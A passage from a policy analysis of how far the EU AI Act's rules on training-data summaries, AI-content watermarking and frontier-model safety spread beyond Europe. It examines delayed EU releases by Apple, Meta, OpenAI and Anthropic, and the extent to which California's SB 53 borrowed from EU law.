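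The figures on day-to-day practice are much lower. Of all the companies, 12.4 percent had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring will not apply until December 2027, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure of the Act.

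That delay leaves time for a better study. Researchers could record what the roughly 96 companies do now, including in products they neither sell nor use in the EU, and repeat the exercise after the duties begin. Suppose a company that cites the Act starts to review automated hiring decisions in Ohio as well as in Germany, though no American law requires this and no American customer has requested it. That would be much stronger evidence of a de facto effect than the citation.

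## Checking training-data summaries and labels on AI-generated content

Developers wrote safety frameworks before EU law called for them, but over the same years some were publishing less about their training data. According to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI disclosed exactly what went into GPT-3 but withheld this information for GPT-4. The technique for hiding watermarks in AI-written text existed for years before most developers used it. A sudden change in training-data disclosure or watermarking should therefore be easier to trace to a law than a new safety framework is. But California also has rules on both subjects, and China has rules on labelling, which makes such a change harder to attribute to the EU.

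### What the EU template asks for

The form that GPAI providers must use for their summaries has three parts, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025):

1. General information: the provider, the model, the date it reached the EU market, and the amount of text, images, audio and video in very broad ranges. The top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process.
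2. Data sources: the names of large public datasets, whether the provider licensed any data, which crawlers it used and when, whether it trained on users' conversations, and which other models produced synthetic data. The provider must also list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies list fewer.
3. Processing: how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

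To protect trade secrets, the template does not require providers to list individual works or disclose the exact mix of sources. The provider has to post the summary on its website, and wherever else it publicly distributes the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market.

### Few summaries until the Commission could fine

The template came out nine days before the duty began on 2 August 2025. That partly excuses OpenAI, which released GPT-5 on 7 August. Google had until November to prepare a summary for Gemini 3, and Mistral had about four months for its 3-series models. Yet all three companies published only a short passage on training data, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes in full. OpenAI's was one sentence and resembled what it had written about earlier models.

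The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which checks each document against 242 metrics. Each summary gets a transparency grade, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, for whether readers can find and understand it. Outsiders cannot see the training data, so they can judge whether a summary is complete much better than whether it is true.

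By 12 January 2026, an exhaustive search had found five training-data summaries. In March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still counted only four providers that had published one, all with small or open-source models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine. The researchers had evaluated 38 of them and found 20 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had all published summaries by then.

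The threat of fines explains this timing better than the duty itself. Companies may also have needed the year to reconstruct their records, but what they published contains little that would take a year to find.

The later tally in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* supports the same reading. It lists summaries for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and most of its later models, but none for six earlier ones, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, although the researchers think the duty to publish covered those too. Meta has published three summaries despite refusing to sign the Code of Practice, so the Act seems to be enough to get summaries published without the Code. In August the researchers found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By early December, after the Commission had written to more than 30 companies about copyright and missing forms, they had also found summaries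 from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

Microsoft is a partial exception. It has posted summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small models from 2023 that don't need one until August 2027.

By December the researchers had found 80 summaries, and 46 models were missing one. The number of summaries had doubled, but the share of models covered had stayed at roughly two-thirds. Both counts are uncertain because the researchers have to find documents by hand, with no official registry, and decide what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a gap only if Sol differs enough from Luna to need its own.

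### Thin documents that anyone can read

In August the typical summary received a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. No provider had said which websites it crawled, although the template calls for this. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so a newspaper could not check whether its articles were included. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, but did not say whether it had used them.

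Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family, which often revealed technical and legal differences between them, while Google wrote one summary for a broad family even where the models and their training differed significantly. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. The best grades went to small, open projects such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Filling in the form is easy for developers that already publish their data, so their high grades probably owe more to their own principles than to the EU.

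Summaries written for Europeans are public, so people everywhere can read them, which may help explain why they are so vague. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that none of them mentioned a data source currently at issue in a lawsuit over AI training. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a list of scraped domains written for the EU could help Reddit in an American court.

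### California's training-data law came first in practice

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI intended for public use in the state to publish "high-level" information about training data but does not define "high-level", according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published something by 1 January. At the time, none had published a summary on the EU template.

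Anyone in Tokyo who read OpenAI's training-data summary in January was therefore reading a document written to comply with California law. Its title cites the California Civil Code, as Goodwin (2026) notes. An analyst who attributed the summary to the AI Act because the EU duty was already five months old would have been wrong. The companies met California's deadline and missed the EU's, which is a little surprising because AB 2013 sets no specific penalty. They may have complied with it sooner because it requires less. xAI sued California over AB 2013 and later published EU summaries for two of its Grok models.

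EU enforcement is easily the best explanation for summaries that follow the EU template. It explains less of what people outside Europe now know about training data, since they already had the Californian disclosures and the EU summaries give little detail. An analyst could measure what the EU added by comparing a company's Californian disclosure with its EU summary line by line and crediting the EU with whatever appears only in the summary.

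None of this is yet evidence that companies extend the duty voluntarily, because they owe a summary for each model they offer in the EU. A completed template for a model sold only outside Europe would be such evidence. Finding one would take a separate search, because the Dublin researchers look for summaries that the Act requires.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to comply.

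The marks that providers must add to AI-generated content are usually invisible. Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use AI to put a visible label on deepfakes and on some published text about matters of public interest. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the text needs no label if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A reader who sees no label in Europe or America therefore can't conclude that the provider has ignored the law.

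A voluntary code, separate from the one for GPAI models, explains how to comply. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, and it calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, along with Meta, which had declined to sign the GPAI code. xAI and Midjourney are not on the list.

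### Marks that appear worldwide

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains why a European rule changed a product everywhere. It also explains that Claude often has several equally good choices for the next word and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage.

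Anthropic says it introduced the watermark to comply with the AI Act and applies it globally because it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". By early December the company still marked text worldwide. It had also added the watermark to many older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

This is very direct evidence of a de facto effect, although it comes from the company itself. The explanation is slightly odd, because switching the watermark off for Americans sounds easy: it works while the model is choosing words and needs no separately trained model. The harder problem is probably knowing where the text will be used, since Claude reaches many people through other companies' products and the Act can cover output used in the EU. Some of what looks like voluntary extension beyond the EU may therefore be caution about where the law directly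 applies.

Extending the watermark also has few drawbacks for Anthropic, which reports no loss of quality, no higher price and a negligible effect on speed. But some users object to marking. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that a free tool for removing AI marks gathered thousands of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day. If enough customers left because of the watermark, Anthropic would have a reason to find a way to confine it to Europe.

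People outside Europe receive marked content but can't always check the marks. Anyone can check the signed metadata that Claude attaches to image files, but the text detector is open only to certain organisations, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and "EU civil society groups". A campaign group in Brazil doesn't appear to qualify, so the text watermark is of little use to it. An analyst who counts watermarks alone would overstate how far the safeguard has spread.

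Other developers had started earlier. Google's SynthID began watermarking AI-generated images in 2023 and later added text, audio and video, according to the newsletter God of Prompt. Anthropic's text watermark is a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presented the signing as a continuation of Google's watermarking work and complained about added regulatory complexity. C2PA, the metadata standard that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta use, also has users outside the AI industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers had adopted it.

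OpenAI is a useful contrast because it marked images but not text. In late August, the newsletter God of Prompt reported that ChatGPT still had no text watermark. OpenAI had reportedly been able to add one for years but worried about false positives and losing users. A newsletter is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have acted since. The delay was not necessarily a breach, because systems already on the market had until December to comply. If OpenAI added a text watermark around that deadline, the EU requirement would be a good explanation, since OpenAI had long avoided adding one.

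Outsiders can test image labels fairly easily by requesting the same picture from Berlin, Tokyo and Ohio, downloading the files and comparing the metadata. For text, they need access to the company's detector or have to rely on what the company says.

### Labelling laws in California and China

| Rule | Start date | Covers text? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Online services offered to the public in China |
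| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | 2 August 2026 | No | Generative AI providers with over a million monthly users |
| Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems | Yes | Providers that place generative systems on the EU market |

California's law, SB 942, took effect on the same day as the EU's, after legislators postponed it from January. The type of content a company marks can therefore help show which law prompted the mark, but the date can't. Barnes & Thornburg attributes Claude's text watermark to new rules in both Europe and California, but SB 942 covers only images, video and audio, not text. Anthropic's explanation mentions only the EU. For a new mark on images, California's law is as good an explanation as the EU's, at least for large providers.

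China's rules came eleven months earlier and require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. They are unlikely to explain anything Anthropic, OpenAI or Google does, because these companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, but they are the first explanation to check for a Chinese developer. If a ByteDance video carried an AI label in Brazil in late 2025, the company had probably built the label for its home market.

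The EU's share of the credit therefore depends on what a company marks. For Claude's text it is very high, since Anthropic names the law and the other two do not apply. A reliable way to limit the watermark by region would change this assessment. If Anthropic found one and switched the watermark off outside Europe, the spillover would end. If it still marked Americans' text, its reason would no longer be technical, and customers or its own policy would deserve some of the credit.

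EU law explains much less of the marking of images, because Google was marking them years before the duty began and the industry already had a common standard. Evidence from small providers could change that conclusion. California's law exempts companies with fewer than a million users, so if several of them began marking images for all their users in the second half of 2026, having marked none before, EU law would be the most likely reason.

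## Reading cases where models and features were withheld from the EU

Anthropic may lack a durable way to confine its watermark to Europe, but other companies have treated the region separately without much trouble by withholding a whole model or feature. Leaving the market is one of the four responses open to a company facing an EU rule, and a company can do this with one product while still selling others there. These cases provide fairly little evidence about whether EU safeguards spread, though news reports often present them as a verdict on EU regulation.

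### What a withheld release can prove

A company that withholds a feature from the EU can evidently tell European users from others well enough to refuse them. Withholding therefore shows that the cost of telling customers apart, which is part of the cost rule, is low. It doesn't show what a second version would cost to build and run, because the company still has only one. The hypothetical developer whose second model would have cost €80 million a year could switch off its chatbot in Europe for the cost of a location check and its lost European profits, and it could do the same if a second model cost €5 million.

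Short delays are weaker evidence still, because they mostly show that a company didn't think a few weeks of European sales were worth a legal risk. Suppose a new voice feature would earn €2 million a month in the EU, and the company's lawyers need three months to check it against EU law. Waiting costs €6 million, so the company waits if it expects an immediate launch to cost more than that in fines and repairs. Keeping the feature out permanently would cost €24 million a year, which would give the company a reason to find out what a separate European version costs.

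An analyst can show that a company maintains two sets of protections only if it has a product on sale in both places. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports, for example, that OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe and that Anthropic adds a section for residents of Brazil. Like the privacy terms of the GDPR era, though, these are documents, which are easy to vary.

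Withheld releases are also a selected group. A developer that applies an EU safeguard everywhere can launch in the EU and the US on the same day, and nobody reports that as news. An analyst cannot tell from withheld releases alone, however many there are, what share of companies extended a safeguard instead.

Cases of withholding have one good use. They supply models not offered in the EU, which are needed to test whether developers extend EU practices voluntarily. An EU-style risk report on one of these models would be weaker evidence of voluntary extension if the developer was simply preparing to launch it in Europe later.

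### GovAI's count of 375 releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study of June 2026, has the best figures on delays. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the US. Roughly nine in ten releases therefore reached Europeans and Americans at the same time, which is when spillover can occur.

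For each delay, the researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of 68 cases. Nine others seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three were in neither group.

The 68 cases appear to combine the EU and the UK. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 for the EU, and 7 percent is about 26 for the UK. These add up to almost 68, so a model withheld from both places probably counts twice. The 82 percent that GovAI attributes to regulation then covers both markets. For the EU alone, the share would be about 70 percent if all 12 cases not attributed to regulation were European, and higher otherwise.

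Public sources are weak evidence of why a company delayed a launch, because much of what outsiders know about the delay is what the company chose to say. A company would rather blame a regulator than admit that its product was unfinished, which could inflate the 56. The figure could also be too low, since a legal department can hold up a launch without anyone announcing it.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Products that handled images, audio or live video seemed to meet more obstacles than text products. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, described the regulation responsible as "primarily the GDPR".

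The UK is a helpful comparison because it kept a data protection law much like the GDPR after leaving the EU, so one would expect similar delays there. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to EU regulators' slowness in explaining how the rules apply to language models. That is plausible, but a company short of staff might well launch first in the UK because it is a single English-speaking country.

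*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release, and that they attached a caution to this finding. The GPAI duties applied for only the last ten months of the eight-year dataset, and the Commission's power to fine began after the dataset ended.

In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU, although the GPAI duties were in force. The companies may have found the Act easy to comply with. Or they may have had no need to delay releases because they were not yet fully complying, since the large developers were still releasing models without the training-data summaries that the Act requires.

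Meta had the highest rate, with about 26 percent of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU and about 15 percent in the UK. The other three companies together must therefore have been below the 11 percent average, so applying that average to Anthropic or Google would probably overstate how often they delayed or withheld models.

In one of the delays, in 2024, Europeans waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which at the time ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. European developers could use the same model through Anthropic's API from the first day, so no rule about the model's training or capabilities was keeping it out of Europe. The cause of the delay concerned the app, perhaps its handling of consumers' personal data, and the case therefore provides no evidence about safeguards built into the model.

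### Apple Intelligence and Siri AI

Apple is not in GovAI's dataset, and its dispute with the EU concerns a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022. The DMA requires very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give rivals access on equal terms (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). This requirement is a competition rule rather than a safeguard, and Apple argues that giving rivals this access would weaken a safeguard.

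In June 2024 Apple announced it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from iPhones and iPads in the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that Apple cited the Digital Markets Act (DMA) as the reason. American iPhones received the first features in October 2024, and European ones received them about five months later, at the end of March 2025.

The second delay has lasted longer. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said the same day that it would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple Watches there cannot use it either, because they need a paired iPhone that has it. Europeans could still use it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that those devices' operating systems do not have gatekeeper status.

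In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple says that EU regulators' interpretation of the DMA would require it to let any rival assistant read users' private data and control their other apps from the day Siri AI launched. Such an assistant could send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing oversight. Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same capabilities as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but it says the Commission refused.

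Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from introducing new products in the EU. He said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a compliant solution, and that an exemption would deny every other AI agent an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. According to a longer transcript in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Regnier added that Apple had been unable to develop a way to connect rivals while meeting EU privacy and security standards.

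Apple and the Commission both describe a plan under which Siri AI would have reached European iPhones before its rivals had full access. Apple calls this a gradual introduction, and the Commission calls it an exemption. Outsiders cannot judge whether a safe solution was possible sooner because they have not seen the proposals.

The most informative detail about the spread of EU rules is that Apple meant the intermediary for the EU. It described the Trusted System Agent as a solution for devices in the EU, and Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) likewise reports that Apple had proposed an "EU-specific solution". Apple was therefore willing to build and maintain a separate European arrangement, which is better evidence of differentiation than the withheld launch. Even if the Commission had accepted the plan, American users would not have gained the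 same choice of assistants.

Talks between Apple and the Commission have continued without a public result. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, held a video call on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. In November Apple began selling HomeView, a $299 home display that relies on Siri AI, in countries including the US, the UK, Canada and India, but not in the EU. Thesis9 (2026) reported in *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* that, as of 5 December, neither HomeView nor Siri AI on the iPhone had an EU launch date.

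HomeView should not count as a second independent case. Apple kept it out of the EU because the display needs a paired iPhone or iPad with Siri AI, and the Apple Watch version is missing for the same reason. An analyst who tallied absent products would count this one dispute several times.

### Meta's licence and OpenAI's voice mode

In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of publicly downloadable models, some of which were multimodal (able to handle images as well as text). The licence withheld rights to the multimodal models from people living in the EU and from companies with their main place of business there. This restriction did not cover the text-only models or people using finished products built on the multimodal ones. For example, a start-up in Berlin could not build on the multimodal models, but its staff could use an American app that did.

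According to Taylor Wessing, Meta cited the GDPR. Earlier that year, Meta had paused a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public posts after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to wait. The timing and the type of product fit GovAI's finding about personal data and images.

The restriction changed who could use the models but not the models themselves. If Meta's difficulty was with the photographs and posts it had used for training, developers in Texas received a model trained on the same material. European data protection law therefore kept a product from European developers without giving Americans any more privacy.

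Meta repeated the restriction in April 2025 for Llama 4, whose models were all multimodal. The restriction may not exempt Meta from the AI Act. A developer avoids the duties of a GPAI provider only by clearly excluding use in the EU, and terms that let Europeans use products containing the model probably don't do that. Meta could still owe a training-data summary for Llama 4 by August 2027, so EU law can apply directly even to a model "withheld from the EU".

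The feature a company withholds can itself be a safeguard. In October 2024 Meta was testing facial recognition to catch fraudulent adverts that used celebrities' faces, but not in the EU. Taylor Wessing quotes Meta's vice president for content policy as saying that European regulation "can sometimes slow down the launch of safety and integrity tools". An analyst comparing the US and the EU that autumn would have found that Americans had a protection Europeans lacked. The difference was due to EU privacy law, not greater concern about fraud in the US.

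OpenAI's delay was much shorter. On 24 September 2024, it released Advanced Voice Mode to paying ChatGPT users, except those in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The feature, which lets users hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT and responds to their tone, reached the EU four weeks later, on 22 October.

A privacy review is a likelier cause of the delay than the AI Act, since all the excluded countries have strict data protection laws, though OpenAI may also have preferred to treat the whole region as one launch. Some commentators blamed the Act because it bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, and Taylor Wessing pairs the Act with OpenAI in its list of delays. But the ban does not cover ordinary consumer conversations, and it did not start until February 2025, when Europeans had already been using the feature for more than three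 months. The UK and Switzerland are not bound by the Act.

### Testing the reasons companies give

According to CEPA, European policymakers have long suspected that companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies say they are only being prudent. Apple certainly had a political aim. It asked the EU to repeal the DMA in a submission to the Commission's review of the law (Apple, 2025), less than nine months before announcing that Siri AI would be missing in the EU. Leaving millions of European iPhone owners without the feature helps Apple press for that change.

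But the products Apple withheld closely match what the DMA covers. If Apple had wanted only to annoy European voters, it could have kept Siri AI off Macs too. Giving up European sales of HomeView also costs Apple money, so the decision is less likely to be a mere gesture, though a company may accept losses to strengthen its position in a negotiation.

Apple would very probably have launched Siri AI on European iPhones without the DMA, whether it feared for its users' data or was bargaining, so an analyst can identify the DMA as the cause without settling Apple's motive. If security was the obstacle, the launch should follow a technical solution. A launch soon after the Commission softened its demands, with little new engineering, would point to bargaining.

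A shortage of computing power should limit access in many countries or put users everywhere on a waiting list, rather than exclude only the EU. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's video generator, Sora, as the latest product withheld because of European and British regulation. OpenAI had also paused new sign-ups in the week it launched Sora, in December 2024, because demand was higher than it expected. The shortage may have made OpenAI less eager to add Europeans quickly, but it cannot explain why they were left out while users in most other countries had access.

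Language support is easier to test as an explanation, because Ireland is in the EU and speaks English. HomeView's assistant works only in English, so Germans might have missed the November launch even without the DMA, but language does not explain why Apple included London and left out Dublin. Missing translations also do not explain Apple's 2024 delay on iPhones. That delay ended just as Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish, but Europeans with Macs had been able to use the English version for months by then.

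The newest rival explanation for a model's absence from the EU is US national security concerns. GovAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released several models in early 2026 only to selected organisations, including GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, which had been widely available. GovAI suggests that these security concerns may now be a greater barrier to Europeans than regulation. An analyst who finds a model unavailable in France should therefore check whether it is available in Japan and Brazil. If it is unavailable there too, EU law is probably not the reason.

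### A checklist for a withheld release

1. **Which law?** Compare the company's explanation with the list of places it left out. Apple's notice on Siri AI names only the 27 EU states, although the GDPR also applies in Norway, so the DMA fits better than privacy law. By contrast, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) reports that Tap to Share, which passes customers' details to shops, is missing from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein too. An analyst should not assume that the DMA explains both.
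2. **Which layer of the product?** Find out whether Europeans could reach the same model another way, such as through an API or on another device. If they could, the obstacle was in the app or the feature, and the case says little about training or risk evaluations.
3. **Did the EU version later match the global one?** If it arrived unchanged, the company may have needed only time or legal advice. If it arrived with extra protections that other users did not get, the company can maintain two versions, and its American users remain a fair comparison.
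4. **Did the global version change?** Compare the American product just before and just after the European launch. A protection that appeared in both places at that point is a sign of spillover.

The main cases give these answers:

| Case | Likely law | Layer | Did the EU version catch up? | Known change elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Unclear, but too early for the AI Act's duties | Web app | Yes, after 71 days | None |
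| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | DMA | Phone and tablet features | Yes, after about five months | None |
| Llama 3.2 multimodal models, 2024 | GDPR | Licence | No, and Llama 4 had the same restriction | None |
| Advanced Voice Mode, 2024 | Probably data protection law | App feature | Yes, after four weeks | None |
| Siri AI, 2026 | DMA | Phone and tablet features | Not by 5 December 2026 | None |

The last column is the least certain, because companies do not announce every change and few outsiders compare versions closely. It also matters most for the Brussels effect, and an older case shows why an analyst should not leave it out.

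OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the Italian data protection regulator objected to how it handled personal data. The service returned four weeks later with an age check for new Italian users and a form that let people in the EU object to the use of their data for training. Three days before the return, OpenAI had also given users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. Of the three changes, only this setting could have been spillover beyond the EU, though OpenAI may have planned it already, since businesses were also worried about confidential data. An analyst who recorded only that ChatGPT had left Italy and come back would have missed it.

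## Separating EU influence from local choice when other laws resemble the AI Act

When a developer publishes a safety framework because California requires one, the EU is still partly responsible if California's legislators took the requirement from EU law. This de jure Brussels effect can mislead even an analyst who correctly identifies the law the company followed.

EU rules can spread into other countries' laws through copying, international bodies, company lobbying and trade conditions. Siegmann and Anderljung expected copying to matter most for AI. International bodies have also carried some EU thinking abroad, since many ideas from the EU's ethics guidelines on AI also appear in OECD principles that 42 countries signed. The other two channels look weaker. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case in which company lobbying produced EU-style rules, a 1996 environmental-management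 standard. As for trade conditions, the AI Act has nothing like the GDPR's adequacy decisions, which let personal data flow freely to countries whose data protection the EU judges good enough.

The United States has seldom copied EU law through any of these channels. One exception is the EU's chemicals law, which reformers in California, Massachusetts and Maine cited in their state-level changes.

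### How to trace a law's descent

As with company frameworks, the best evidence of copying is a detail that the EU invented, such as an odd number or an unusual definition. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a 2012 count that applied this idea to privacy laws. It used ten elements that the EU's 1995 data protection directive had added to earlier agreements by the OECD and the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Of 33 privacy laws outside Europe, 19 contained at least seven of the elements, and 13 contained at least nine. A similar count for AI would have to leave out anything already in the Seoul commitments, the G7 code or President Biden's 2023 executive order, because a government could have taken it from there.

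Drafting papers can name a law's sources directly, but politicians have reasons to mention some sources and not others. A governor who wants to look like a world leader gains little by crediting the EU, while a legislator in a country that admires EU law may exaggerate its influence. The context of a citation also matters, because an expert may mention the AI Act as a model, as a contrast or only as background.

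To work out which law imposed a duty first, the analyst should date each duty separately, because legislators often add duties long after they introduce a bill. The analyst should also consider drafts. The AI Act was public in draft for three years before it became law, so legislators elsewhere could have borrowed from it for a 2023 statute.

Features that the AI Act lacks must have come from somewhere else, and a law with many of them was probably a local project. Leaving out a feature of the AI Act is weaker evidence of local choice, because legislators may have copied the feature and then removed it under pressure from companies.

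### What California took from the EU

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers much of the same ground as the Code's safety chapter:

| | SB 53 | The Code's safety chapter and the Act behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the Commission |
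| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No comparable figure |
| Publication | The framework itself, with redactions | Summaries, and only where needed |
| Outside evaluators | Developer says how far it used them | Required, with exceptions |
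| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | Risk assessment throughout development |
| Dates | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of annual turnover |

California's law and the EU's rules share a general plan, but companies had used it in their own frameworks since 2023, so California may not have taken it from the EU. Most of the details differ. California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in Biden's executive order. The best textual clue to EU influence is the 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents. SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed 72 hours, so the later bill moved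 towards an EU figure. Still, 15 days is an ordinary length for a deadline, and companies were lobbying for more time.

One drafting paper, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), does name the EU. In this analysis for legislators, the committee's staff wrote that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The sentence comes just after a quotation praising the EU's flexible criteria, in a passage about which developers the law should cover. An earlier version of SB 53 had some of that flexibility, because it let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. The final version only lets a state department recommend that the legislature change the definition. California therefore dropped much of the flexibility that the staff most plausibly had in mind.

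The "Working Group" was a panel of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), refers to the AI Act on training data, whistleblowers and compute thresholds, usually alongside other sources such as the G7 and Seoul commitments. Its main arguments rest on the history of tobacco, energy and the internet. The report also advises California to harmonise new transparency rules with existing ones, "possibly in other jurisdictions", so that companies do not duplicate work. EU law could have influenced legislators through that advice even if they copied none of its text.

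The panel certainly knew the EU's plans, since Bommasani also worked on the Code, as did two reviewers of the Californian draft, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung. This doesn't show that the panel took any rule from the Code, because each recommendation is broad enough that it could have come from several sources.

SB 53's supporters traced the bill to California and the companies, not to the EU. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter in which one of the bill's sponsors and its allies call the Californian report the foundation of the bill and describe the new duties as minimal compared with what companies already do voluntarily. Anthropic told legislators much the same. These arguments were meant to win votes, since a bill that changes little is easier to support, but the company frameworks did come first.

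SB 53 could have borrowed from the final Code, even though its sponsor introduced the bill six months earlier, on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Assembly added the duty to publish a framework only after the Senate had passed the bill on 28 May. The experts' final report came out on 17 June and the Code on 10 July, so legislators had time to read both before they settled the wording in September.

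SB 1047 is better evidence of where the idea came from. California's legislature passed it before the Code's first draft existed, and it called for written safety protocols, risk assessments and outside audits. CSIS reports that even European supporters of AI safety would have thought it too burdensome.

State politics explains much of what SB 53 leaves out. To meet opponents' objections, legislators removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also included provisions with no EU model, such as a plan for a public computing cluster and a way for the public to report incidents. The law lets the state accept equivalent federal rules in place of some of its own, but not equivalent EU rules.

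The EU therefore appears to have influenced SB 53 only slightly. California would very probably have passed a similar law without the AI Act, since its legislature had already passed a tougher one. EU influence could grow as companies update their frameworks, because SB 53 requires them to explain how they incorporate international standards and industry best practice. If following the Code becomes normal industry practice, EU rules could enter Californian frameworks without a change to Californian law.

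### New York's RAISE Act

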